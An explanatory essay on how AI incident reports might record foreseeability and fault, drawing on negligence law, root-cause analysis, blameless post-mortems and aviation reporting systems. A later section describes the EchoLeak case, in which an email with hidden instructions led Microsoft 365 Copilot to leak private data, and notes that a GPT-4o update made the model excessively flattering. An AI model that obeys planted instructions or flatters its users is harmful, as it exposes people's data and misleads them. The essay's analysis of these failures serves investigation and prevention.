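Hoffmann acknowledges that dividing harm into intentional and unintentional simplifies what is really a spectrum, which runs from consequences nobody could have foreseen to obviously intentional harms. Many incidents fall in between, where developers and deployers neglected to consider the possible effects or showed "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Judging these cases with certainty would require knowing how the companies made their decisions. That information is generally not available, so Hoffmann treated edge cases as unintentional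 unless there was evidence to the contrary.

This is a reasonable rule for a researcher working from news stories, who would otherwise have to accuse companies without proof. But it means the unintentional group includes an unknown number of cases of neglect, and perhaps some of recklessness. A reader who sees only the totals could easily conclude that most AI harm is bad luck.

Hoffmann's study handles another gap in the evidence better. Its chart has a separate bar for the 48 cases where Hoffmann couldn't distinguish harm by design from misuse. A foreseeability field with "unknown" as one of its values would likewise separate the cases where neglect is uncertain. Hoffmann suggests something similar for future work, a more detailed representation of intent.

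The lack of inside evidence is also a reason to ask companies for it. Hoffmann calls for mandatory incident reporting so that researchers can get detailed information about the AI systems involved. If the forms also asked what the company knew before the incident, at least some companies would answer honestly, and a false answer would be on file if internal emails later contradicted it.

### When "defective" hides a decision

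Calling something a malfunction implies that the product normally works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that critics of AI, as well as its promoters, were too quick to assume that AI products work. They started with a journalists' collection of more than 800 AI controversies and selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted these failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that appear after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

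Several AI failures are hard to describe as accidents. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. Other developers have tried to detect "criminality" from people's faces, which no engineering can make possible, so a bug report on such a system would not help.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a database of police mugshots, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should accept a match only at a confidence level of 95% or 99%, whereas the ACLU had used the default setting. But according to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise them was buried in manuals that users didn't read. At least one police client said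 it had not known about the advice. If an incident report described the 28 errors as false matches, engineers would try to improve the matching, but it was more urgent to change two decisions Amazon had made, the default setting and the way it sold the product.

The paper is now partly historical, because its cases predate ChatGPT and AI products work much better than they did then, though a better product can still be sold for a job it isn't suited to. The researchers also selected cases in which the technology had failed, so their collection can't show what share of AI incidents come from products that should never have been on sale.

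Raji and colleagues also argued that product liability, which makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, could apply especially easily where an engineering error was foreseeable and the company should have built a version that worked. At the time, no American court had reached a product-liability verdict over defective software. The law firm Anderson Kill describes several pending lawsuits that test the idea, all over the deaths of minors who had become emotionally attached to chatbots. The plaintiffs argue that the chatbots' design made such harm foreseeable and that courts should treat the chatbots as defective products.

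### Blaming the algorithm

Companies can also hide a decision by blaming the AI. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that treating an algorithm as the responsible party shields the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped it. A hospital might say "the algorithm made the decision" and leave out that people bought the algorithm and told staff to follow it. Killoran and Park point out that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every cause but can still hold people responsible for decisions about design and use.

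Nevertheless, they think public anger at AI contains useful information, and they link each of three kinds of complaint to a remedy. If people say they don't understand what the system did, it probably needs to be more transparent. If they say it overruled them, somebody should restore human control. If they condemn the outcome as unacceptable, a technical fix won't be enough, and the institution has to reconsider the norms under which it uses the system.

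This opinion article contains no new data, and neither it nor the paper by Raji and colleagues proposes a foreseeability field. Public anger is weak evidence of what a company knew, because people may condemn an accident that nobody could have foreseen. But the complaints could help investigators decide where to look.

Killoran and Park take their main example from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His family and others allege that an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care, denied care that their doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because very few patients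 appeal.

UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. According to the company, its care coordinators can approve care, but only a physician can refuse coverage. The case is undecided, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027, more than four years after the families sued.

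The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be far below 90%. Still, a company that loses nine out of ten appeals has good reason to check the denials that nobody appealed.

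Suppose the tool did contribute to wrongful denials. If the company had no reason to suspect errors, the incident was a malfunction, and engineers should recalibrate the model. If many denials were reversed on appeal and nobody investigated, it was an unmitigated risk, and the company should audit its denials whenever many appeals succeed. If managers knew about the errors and counted on patients not to appeal, it was a deliberate choice, and a more accurate model would not change their incentives. Potter, a critic of the industry, writes that internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is correct, the target needs attention at least as much as the algorithm does.

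The plaintiffs had to sue to get the evidence. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes a March 2026 order requiring the company to hand over documents analysing nH Predict and material about its internal AI review board, with some records dating back to January 2017. The law firm notes that these documents will not be public. An incident report that recorded what the company knew beforehand could have given regulators some of this information years earlier. It would not have settled this dispute, because a company that denies its algorithm made any decisions would presumably also deny that there was an AI incident to report.

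### How much protection is enough

Some known risks are reasonable to leave in place, so anyone who records foreseeability needs a way to tell which. Negligence law weighs a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and American courts have often done so with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that an owner is careless if

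B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution only lowers the probability, P stands for the reduction.

Here is how the test might work for the pharmacy. The numbers are invented, and all costs and probabilities are for one year. A serious injury costs $2 million, counting everything the child and the family lose.

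| Precaution | Burden (B) | Chance of a serious injury, without and with it | Expected loss avoided (P × L) | Careless to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add brand names to the filter | $5,000 | 5% and 1% | $80,000 | Yes |
| Have a pharmacist read every conversation | $600,000 | 1% and 0% | $20,000 | No |
| Run enough extra tests to find the update error | $50,000 | 0.001% and 0% | $20 | No |
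| Keep the filter on and hire another pharmacist to shorten the wait | $90,000 | 30% and 1% | $580,000 | Yes |

Adding the brand names costs $5,000 and avoids an expected loss of $80,000, so leaving them out is careless. Adding them still leaves a 1% chance of an injury. Removing that risk would cost $600,000 and avoid an expected loss of $20,000, so the pharmacy can reasonably accept it. If a child is injured despite the added names, the incident is a deliberate deployment choice but not a careless one, because the pharmacy foresaw the harm and accepted the risk.

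The calculation for the update error has to use the probability as it looked before the event. Once the injury has happened, a $50,000 test that would have prevented $2 million in harm looks like a bargain, but beforehand it was one of a great many expensive tests for errors that would almost certainly never occur.

The relevant burden is that of the cheapest precaution that would have worked, as the last row shows. The managers might say that keeping the filter on would cost them $700,000 in lost business, more than the $580,000 it would save, but they could have kept most of that business by hiring another pharmacist for $90,000.

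The formula is often usable even though nobody knows the real probabilities, especially for a new kind of AI system. Adding the brand names costs $5,000, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $2 million injury by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Almost any sensible estimate gives the same answer. Having a pharmacist read everything would have to lower the chance by 30 percentage points to justify its cost. The formula is least helpful when the cost of a precaution is close to the expected harm it would prevent, and in those cases it would be unfair to call the company careless.

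With AI, some burdens are also larger than they look. Hoffmann notes that safeguards against phishing emails are likely to stop a model from writing some ordinary emails too. This lost usefulness belongs in B along with the engineers' wages. The test also raises a moral difficulty, because the company saves the money and somebody else's child gets hurt. A company that passes the test may still owe the family compensation.

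### Is everything foreseeable?

The most serious objection to recording foreseeability is that almost any harm is foreseeable if somebody describes it generally enough, as in the flaming rat case. A hostile investigator and the company's lawyer could put the same wrong answer in different classes by describing it differently, and the classes are worthless if they depend on who writes the description.

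The best reply is to require each entry to name the specific failure and a precaution that was available at the time. The failure should be described at the level of detail at which a developer could have chosen that precaution. An engineer can act on "the filter doesn't recognise brand names" but not on "the chatbot may give wrong answers". Requiring a precaution also rules out descriptions that are too narrow. No one could have predicted that this father would ask about this painkiller that evening, but a longer list of drug names would still have protected his child.

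Software security has a method for this. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) scores each type of protection from 1 to 3 on cost, how widely people know about it, and technical feasibility. A total of 3 or 4 means "easy", and NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* calls a flaw unforgivable if the protections against it are easy. For example, checking that input has the expected form scores 3, while choosing a safer programming language scores 8. The scores assume that developers build the protection in from the start, since adding it later costs much more.

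A scorer using this method doesn't have to find out what a developer was thinking. A complete list of drug names would surely score 3, so the pharmacy's filter would be unforgivable even if the tester had never filed a warning. Many AI failures would be harder to score. Hoffmann points out that effective patches for a known weakness in a model may not exist, and that a defence against one attack often fails against a similar one. A fair scorer would have to forgive more of these failures. Listing flaws also doesn't eliminate them. According to the NCSC, most of the 13 flaws that a 2007 paper called unforgivable still exist in some form.

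Sometimes a very general description is enough, because the available precaution is not to launch the product. This is usually a heavy burden, since everybody loses whatever good the product would have done. But if the product does nothing useful, the burden is close to zero and, as Raji and colleagues argue, there is nothing to weigh against the harm. For example, an authority that expects its face recognition to be wrong every time doesn't need to predict which passenger it will misidentify.

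The reply is vulnerable to hindsight bias, because after an accident it is easy to think of a precaution that would have prevented it. Each entry should therefore cite evidence from before the incident, such as a test result, a complaint, an earlier incident elsewhere or published safety advice. The tester's warning from March would be enough for the missing brand names. An investigator would find no such evidence for the update error, so the pharmacy could fairly call it a malfunction.

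## The case for keeping fault out of incident reports

Many safety engineers would leave foreseeability out of an incident report even when there is good evidence of what people knew. They worry that the question of who should have known is too easy to answer. Investigators tend to stop once they can name a person, and the conditions that led to the mistake remain for the next person in the job.

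MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* recounts a railway example from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railway workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains. Managers blamed the workers' errors. The death rate fell after the government banned coupling by hand.

Punishing someone can make the problem harder to see. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) quotes a NASA safety panel's warning that disciplinary action gives an organisation false confidence that it has removed the problem, when the root cause probably remains.

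The railway example shows only the harm of blaming the workers and looking no further. After the first few thousand deaths, the managers could have foreseen more, and a report that recorded this would have directed attention to the people who could change the equipment.

The English health service has stronger arguments and has turned them into rules. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework 2020* (2020) bars safety investigators from holding "any individual or organisation to account", and therefore from judging whether an incident was avoidable, preventable or predictable. A foreseeability field would have broken this rule. The current version, NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, still excludes blame, culpability and preventability. Coroners, the police, employers and professional regulators can look into such questions, but only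 separately.

One reason for the rule is hindsight bias. NHS England and NHS Improvement cite research on disasters to argue that most people involved in an incident could not have foreseen that their actions would end badly, however obvious the outcome looks afterwards. They also fear that people who feel judged will stop helping investigators, though how far blame has this effect is an empirical question.

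Their remaining, less familiar reason is that a finding about foreseeability can seem to contradict a report's recommendations. Investigators deliberately use hindsight to find steps that would prevent a repeat. In the version of the online pharmacy case where a faulty update let a medical question past the filter, good investigators would recommend testing what happens when two messages arrive at the same instant. If they also had to classify the incident, they would have to add that no competent developer would have run that test beforehand, and a lawyer for the family could present the two statements as a contradiction.

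The argument from hindsight is weaker for AI companies than for hospitals. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial has a few seconds to notice. A company preparing to release a chatbot may have months, a test team and a written list of risks, so it is more likely to have foreseen what went wrong.

### Root-cause analysis step by step

Root-cause analysis is a structured investigation of the technical and organisational conditions that caused an incident. Hospitals have used it since the 1990s. Early versions were sometimes little more than brainstorming, but *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes a fuller sequence of steps.

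The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends that a team of four to six people who had no part in the incident investigate it. They should start within 72 hours, while memories are fresh, and interview the people who were there. The team first builds a timeline, with evidence for each event. Next they look for active failures, the errors and breakdowns closest to the harm. Then they look for latent conditions, such as understaffing or a confusing screen, which may have existed for years without hurting anyone. Both are contributing factors, the conditions that together produced the incident.

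Teams often ask "why" about five times to trace an error to the conditions behind it. *Root Cause Analysis*, a review of laboratory problems, gives the example of badly stained tissue samples. The technician had followed the procedure, but the staining chemicals were in poor condition, perhaps because of improper washing. Nobody had replaced them because the laboratory had no new ones, and it had none because nobody had ordered them on schedule. The proposed fix is a minimum stock level for each chemical.

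That is a much better repair than telling the technician to be careful, but the example also shows two flaws in the method. One answer mentioned improper washing, but the next question was about the supply of stains, so the washing dropped out of the analysis. Fresh stains will go bad too if nobody fixes the washing. Stopping at five questions is also arbitrary, since a sixth, about why nobody had placed the order, might have led to a budget cut or an employee on sick leave.

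NHS England and NHS Improvement told investigators to stop using the "five whys", which they consider inadequate when used literally, in a straight line or alone. They also dropped the term "root cause analysis" because it wrongly implies a single cause. The National Patient Safety Foundation agrees with that criticism but kept the term because people in health care already use it.

Investigators can also adopt rules that make it harder to end an investigation by blaming a person. The US Veterans Health Administration adapted five such rules from a report on errors in aircraft maintenance. According to *How to perform a root cause analysis*, one rule is that a human error must have a preceding cause, and another is that a violation of procedure is never itself a root cause. Investigators also have to avoid negative and vague descriptions, such as "the doctor was careless." In an example of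 an acceptable finding from the Betsy Lehman Center's *The 5 Rules of Causation*, noise and activity in an emergency department distracted a junior doctor who was entering medication orders, which made a wrong dose more likely.

Many investigators still look no further than the doctor for a cause. *Our first review*, a study of root-cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals, classed about 46% of the causes they identified as staff behaviour, such as lapses of concentration. Some reports gave no other kind of cause. In *Investigating the investigations*, a 2026 study, senior healthcare leaders complained that investigations neglect the organisational context and fail to stop the same type of incident from recurring.

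These findings support the worry that inquiries end early, but they also suggest that leaving out fault is not enough to prevent this. Root-cause analysis is meant for learning, yet its users blamed staff even without a foreseeability field that might encourage blame. They probably needed a method that required them to look further up the organisation.

### Why the decision made sense

Leveson developed such a method, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). In CAST, equipment, operators, managers and regulators all help control a hazard, and an accident means that their combined control was inadequate. The analyst starts with the physical events and works upwards, adding people and organisations as needed to explain what happened at the level below.

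For each component, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, what it did or failed to do that was unsafe, the circumstances in which it acted, and what the people involved wrongly believed. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, the analyst should assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and find out why each decision made sense to the people who made it. A list of what they should have done doesn't explain why they acted as they did.

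The course notes apply this to Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilots took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. They didn't check their compass against the runway's heading, and they broke a rule by chatting for 40 seconds when they should have discussed only the flight. An investigator in a hurry could have ended the report with these errors.

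The pilots' choices look different in context. Construction had changed the route to the correct runway, but their chart still showed the old route. It was dark, they were short of sleep, and the two runways looked very similar from where they were. They believed lights were out all over the airport, so the lack of runway lights didn't surprise them. The airport had faxed a notice about the changes to the airline, which did not pass it on to the crew. Comair had no set procedure for confirming the runway.

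Even the chatting has an explanation. Comair was bankrupt and was demanding large wage concessions, and its pilots often talked about that.

One person was doing two jobs in the control tower. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, wanted two controllers on duty but had said so only verbally. Its officials believed that limiting the overtime budget had nothing to do with safety. Retraining the pilots would not have changed any of these conditions.

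A CAST analysis can find much that an ordinary investigation misses. In 2024, Harrington and colleagues studied an incident involving laboratory data and, according to MIT's list of CAST studies, made dozens of recommendations beyond the changes that followed the first investigation. A long list of recommendations isn't necessarily good, because someone has to carry them out and the strength of the repairs matters more than their number.

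The method also takes time and skill. HSSIB, which investigates safety in English health care, found in *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* that hospital investigations often still cover only one part of a patient's care. It also found that coroners' expectations can influence how a hospital decides to learn from an incident, so keeping that learning separate from the coroner's process is harder than it appears from the rules.

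### Blameless post-mortems

Engineers who run large online services have their own version of this approach, the *blameless post-mortem*. AI developers probably know it better than CAST, since they run online services too. In the post-mortem, engineers write down what happened, what harm it did, how they stopped it, why it happened and what they will do to prevent a repeat.

Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are the loss of any data, a visible outage above a certain length, and a failure that the monitoring system missed. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for one. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, that the root-cause analysis goes deep enough and that the repairs have the right priority. The team then shares the document as widely within the company as is useful.

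The writers must identify causes "without indicting any individual or team". They assume everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. They do this because a company can't fix people, but it can fix the systems and processes that gave them incomplete or incorrect information. Google also rewards openness. One engineer released a change that, despite thorough testing, took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it immediately, described the incident at a company-wide meeting, and received two bonuses and a round of applause.

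Google credits this culture with fewer outages but offers no figures, and a company that invests in post-mortems presumably also invests in other safeguards, which could explain the result. The comparison with AI incidents is also imperfect because the reports have different readers. A post-mortem is mainly for colleagues, who want the service to work and have little reason to sue. The readers of a report on an injured child include the parents, a regulator and the company's competitors.

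### The pharmacy's unread warning

In the second version of the pharmacy case, nobody read the tester's March warning about brand names. This case is a good test of the systems approach because it looks like plain neglect. Suppose investigators using CAST talked to everyone involved and found the following.

| Who | Responsibility | What went wrong | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
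| Engineer | Build a filter that catches medical questions | Used a list without brand names | The list came from the stock system, which files drugs by generic name and had always been reliable |
| Tester | Report failures | Filed the warning and did not follow it up | An automatic reply said that the warning was under review |
| Manager who closed the old team | Hand over its duties | Left its queue without an owner | The handover form covered staff, budgets and software, but not warnings |
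| Release manager | Check for open warnings before each release | Approved three releases after March | The screen showed no open warnings, because it counted only the queues of existing teams |
| Executives | Make sure that somebody deals with warnings | Never asked what had happened to the old ones | Their monthly figures showed fewer open warnings, which looked like progress |

The label "foreseeable but unmitigated" fits this case, but it would also fit if a manager had read the warning and forgotten it, or if nobody had ever tested brand names. Each situation needs a different fix. Here, the pharmacy should add the brand names and correct the screen, the handover form and the automatic reply. The screen is perhaps the most important, because if it is left uncorrected, every future reorganisation would hide some of the company's warnings and make it look safer.

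The label might even lead to a worse repair. Someone who knows only that nobody acted on a warning may conclude that testers should be more persistent. The pharmacy would then hold a training session, and the next warning would get the same automatic reply.

This weakens one argument for recording foreseeability. Its supporters sensibly advise clearing out the dead queue, but that advice follows from the account of what happened with the queue, not from how the incident was classified.

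But tables like this one are hard to tally. A regulator would have to read hundreds of them to count how many of last year's incidents followed an ignored warning, whereas a simple label field would give a rough answer in seconds. The label is therefore more useful for comparing many incidents than for deciding what to fix after one.

### Why AI incidents are harder to analyse

If a pilot uses the wrong runway and survives, an investigator can ask why it looked right. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, buys the wrong product or deletes a file, the investigator depends mainly on records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw on methods for studying human error to set out which records investigators need.

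One framework sorts the causes of AI agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

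Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into four stages, which they illustrate with an agent that adds payments to a website. The agent may overlook code that already exists (observation) or miss that subscriptions need repeated billing (understanding). It may build its own form for card details when a safer standard one is available (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (execution).

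To tell these causes apart, investigators need three groups of records:

- activity logs, with the user's request, everything the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions;
- documents about the system, including the exact version and a log of recent changes;
- information about the tools, such as what the agent had permission to do and which errors occurred.

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why these records matter. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the surrounding software had failed to block the malicious input and the leak. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for genuine requests or had recognized them as malicious and complied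 anyway. A patch for one of these failures might do little about the other.

Better records would not solve everything, because an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. Companies also don't always keep records for long. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies kept nothing unless the law required it. If a complaint arrives after two months, the records may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation begins, and keep logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

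Sometimes even the developer can't establish the cause of an incident. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute at a NIST workshop, Turri (2026) gave three reasons. An AI system's behaviour depends closely on where it is used and on the data and components around it, so the same model may fail in one company and work in another. A fault can enter at many points, including when engineers update the data, retrain the model or respond to an earlier incident. It is also hard to tell why a system did something from what it did.

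In a famous case, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. Without that date, nobody can complete the first step of a root-cause analysis, let alone work out what officials knew at the time.

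An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering, illustrates how hard it can be to determine why an AI incident happened. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and that it suspected the combination was at fault. This was only a hypothesis, even though OpenAI had the logs, the code and the model itself.

A report limited to causes may not contain much if the technical cause never becomes clear. It is sometimes easier to establish what the developer knew, because test results and emails have dates and authors. For example, an investigator who never learns why a model flatters its users could still find out in an afternoon whether testers had complained about it before the release.

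The records that Ezell and colleagues recommend would only partly help with that. They include evaluation results and the developer's risk mitigations, so they might include the pharmacy tester's finding about brand names. They would not cover the dead queue or the misleading screen, because they describe the AI system and its tools more than the organisation around them. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model does cover organisations, with separate levels for supervision and organisational influence.

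Turri suggests a mandatory federal repository of incident reports and an anonymous channel where engineers could describe failures without fear of repercussions. An engineer who saw the queue disappear might be more willing to mention it through that channel.

### Does leaving out blame protect executives?

Blameless methods were designed largely for workers such as nurses, pilots and on-call engineers. These workers often have little control over their working conditions, so it is reasonable not to blame them for their mistakes. But executives decide those conditions. A method designed to protect a tired nurse could also protect the executives who cut the night shift, if investigators apply it to them in the same way.

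In the third version of the pharmacy case, managers switched off a working filter. It would be strange to begin the post-mortem with Google's assumption that everybody did the right thing with the information they had, because the managers' own memo contained the relevant information.

The National Patient Safety Foundation excludes some events from blameless review, including crimes, abuse of patients, drug or alcohol abuse by staff, and acts that the organisation itself defines as deliberately unsafe. But a company that writes its own definition is unlikely to include its product launches. The foundation also keeps managers off the review team if the event happened in their area of responsibility. That is a good rule for a ward manager, but it would keep a chief executive off every review team, because a chief executive is responsible for the whole company.

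Supporters of the systems approach reasonably reply that investigators can record an executive's decision as a cause without judging it. The Comair analysis, for example, lists the airline's use of tactics that put its staff under stress among the unsafe actions, along with the pilots' turn onto the wrong runway. It notes that the company saw no connection between those tactics and safety, but doesn't say whether the company was negligent.

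In a 2025 study, also on MIT's list, Veras Neto, Rose and Thomas applied the method to a deliberate decision about the Sikorsky S92A helicopter. The helicopter is not certified to operate on raised helidecks, but it works mainly offshore, under exemptions that the FAA authorised. They analysed a hypothetical accident based closely on a real incident, identified unsafe decisions by the crew, the operator, the manufacturer and the FAA, and explained the pressures behind them. They called decisions unsafe because of what they led to, so the FAA might still have had good reasons for the exemptions.

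The pharmacy's report could likewise record that managers switched off the filter because usage was below target, that they had predicted some wrong medical answers in their memo, and that nobody outside the product team had to approve the change. Readers could tell that the choice was deliberate, with or without a label, though they could still disagree about whether it was reasonable. Such a report should mostly satisfy people who want foreseeability on record, as well as Leveson, whose paper on accident models calls for engineers to learn about social and organisational causes instead of assigning blame.

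Getting a company to write such an analysis is harder. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, wrote the analysis of flight 5191 as a thesis, so the airline's management didn't have to approve his conclusions. At the pharmacy, managers might well have to approve the conclusions, and they could stop the inquiry at the missing filter. No outsider would notice unless the form required the company to say who had removed the filter and what they had expected to happen.

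Investigators also cannot avoid judgement altogether. Under the last of the Veterans Health Administration's five rules, a failure to act counts as a cause only if somebody already had a duty to act. In the second version of the pharmacy case, if nobody had a duty to read the warnings left by the disbanded team, leaving them unread was not a cause of the injury. An investigator who finds that absurd has to say who should have had that duty, which is close to saying who was at fault.

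## The case for collecting facts first and judging fault separately

Investigators could record the facts, including who knew what and when, and leave it to a court, a regulator or a later stage of the same process to decide whether the harm was foreseeable.

On this view, the pharmacy's report should contain the managers' memo and the date of the tester's warning, and somebody else should decide what the pharmacy ought to have foreseen. Supporters want that decision made eventually, so the facts have to be good enough to support it.

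Aviation has worked roughly this way for decades.

### Accident investigation under Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The country where an accident happens normally investigates it. That country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within 12 months, according to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO.

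The only purpose of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent accidents. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains that any proceeding to apportion blame must be separate from the investigation, and that naming a cause doesn't imply that anyone was at fault. Investigators can therefore write that a pilot took off from the wrong runway without deciding whether the pilot was negligent.

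The final report is public, but investigators must normally keep some of the evidence behind it from courts, employers and the press. The protected evidence includes witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical information and draft reports. ICAO's reason is that people will stop talking to investigators if prosecutors or employers can later use their words against them.

Each country designates an authority, often a court, that can release a protected record if the public interest in doing so outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations. Before releasing a record for a trial or disciplinary case, the authority must be satisfied that an important disputed fact can't be settled without it. It then considers, among other things, whether the people concerned consent, whether it can remove their names, and whether the record reasonably suggests gross negligence, wilful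 misconduct or criminal intent. So although aviation accident reports don't cover whether anyone was reckless, the authority may have to judge this provisionally when deciding who can see the evidence.

Ordinary company documents get much less protection. ICAO wants investigators to keep copies rather than originals where possible, and to refer anyone else who needs a document to its original source. Under such rules, the injured child's family could still demand the managers' memo from the pharmacy, but they would have much more trouble getting the investigators' interviews with the managers.

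### Accident reports in American courts

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Its investigations have no opposing parties and do not determine rights, liability or blame, according to the federal rule in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*.

The U.S. Code backs this up by barring the use of any part of a Board accident report in a civil lawsuit for damages over a matter the report mentions. ICAO lists a complete ban like this as one option for countries to consider. A milder option is to let courts use the factual parts of a report but not its analysis, conclusions or recommendations.

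American courts can apply the ban strictly. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes a case, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, in which one side relied on a Board report and argued that it was using only the factual findings. The court struck out the report anyway, along with the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The ban stops the Board's opinion from deciding a lawsuit, but an airline can still lose on other evidence, such as the separate factual records the NTSB issues or what the airline and its staff say when lawyers question them.

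A less famous rule is more relevant to AI companies because it protects reports written by the company that may have caused the accident. *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, a section of the U.S. Code, also bars the use in those lawsuits of accident reports that railway companies file with the government. Congress could protect AI developers' mandatory incident reports in the same way, and nobody would first have to decide whether a developer had been careless.

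### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Accident investigations start after someone has been hurt. Aviation also has a system for addressing mistakes before they lead to an accident. It was set up after a crash that a warning might have prevented.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. After the crash, the FAA agreed to pay for a reporting system and asked NASA to run it, because NASA doesn't punish pilots. The reporting system opened in April 1976.

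Anyone can send in a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The analysts who read it are not allowed to work for the FAA or an airline. They remove everything that could identify the people involved, and NASA returns the slip with the reporter's name on it and keeps no copy.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes an incident he reported himself. While he was flying in California, another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. The controller had told him to stay out of a controlled area, but he thought he had permission to enter and flew through a corner of it. Nobody was in danger, but the same misunderstanding could have been serious in busier airspace.

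Reporters get two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The first concerns the report. The FAA will not use it, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone. The second concerns the penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence on four conditions:

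- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

Confidentiality does not cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them.

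Aviation offers a clear example of the facts-first approach. NASA learns from a pilot's mistake without having to decide whether the pilot should have known better. The FAA considers that later, using different evidence, if it takes enforcement action. The factors it weighs include "the hazard to safety of others, which should have been foreseen", and whether the violation was deliberate.

The system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it began. In February 2026 it received 8,846, and NASA issued 36 safety alerts. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing on the cost of the programme, projects up to 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines would forward about 85% of them from their own internal systems. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year.

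The same design did much worse on the railways. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined NASA's confidential reporting system for railway workers, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. A neutral agency and a promise of protection are evidently not enough to make companies take part.

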